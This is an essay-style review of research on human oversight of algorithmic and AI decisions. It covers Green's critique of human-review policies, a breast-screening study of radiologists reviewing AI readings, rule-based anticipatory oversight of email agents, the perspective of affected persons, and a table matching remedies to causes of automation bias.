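In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examines 41 policies and argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. Such a policy can be worse than useless, because the promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved its output.

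Green would put the main burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review its case. The objection has become more pressing in the United States, where, according to Tech Policy Press, human review is becoming the default safeguard in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in state bills.

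One reply is that some people do oversee machines well. The child welfare teams that Grimon and Mills studied did, and Green accepts that some improvement is probably possible. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or by another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers, and these may have been easier to dismiss. Even after review, 20.8% of women in an ordinary screening population would have been called back if the AI read first, compared with 16.8% if a human did.

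Another reply is to do part of the oversight earlier. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) agree that case-by-case checking is fragile, and think it unworkable for agents that take many small actions. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her email. She would set rules for what it may send and what it must refer to her, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. She would have to answer for the results even when she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

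Rules set in advance reduce the number of actions that need a person's attention, but that person still has to read the logs carefully and recognise a bad decision. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case for the approach but do not test it. They acknowledge that it could create an illusion of control.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight usually focus on the operator and neglect the person whose life the decision affects. That person also needs to be able to understand and question the decision. An appeal can catch errors that a reviewer missed, but only if the person suspects a mistake and has the means to object.

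Green's argument is strongest against laws that require a human reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer catches errors. It is weaker against a law that requires such evidence. To provide it, an agency could plant errors in a trial of the proposed system, publish the share that reviewers caught, and abandon the plan if that share was too low.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Strength of evidence |
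|---|---|---|
| Showing how reliable the machine is | Belief in the machine | Limited; depends on how well the signal matches real errors |
| Making evidence quicker to check | Effort | Moderate; several experiments, mostly outside real workplaces |
| Judging first | Attention, and skill through practice | Mixed; wrong advice still misleads, and people may lose some benefit of right advice |
| Forcing a pause | Attention | Mixed; fewer wrong answers accepted in one experiment, no benefit in another |
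| Planting errors and giving feedback | Attention and belief in the machine | Indirect for modern AI |
| Practising without AI | Skill | Fairly good for learners, weak for experts |
| Accountability for how people decide | Responsibility | Moderate for simple automation, little for modern AI |
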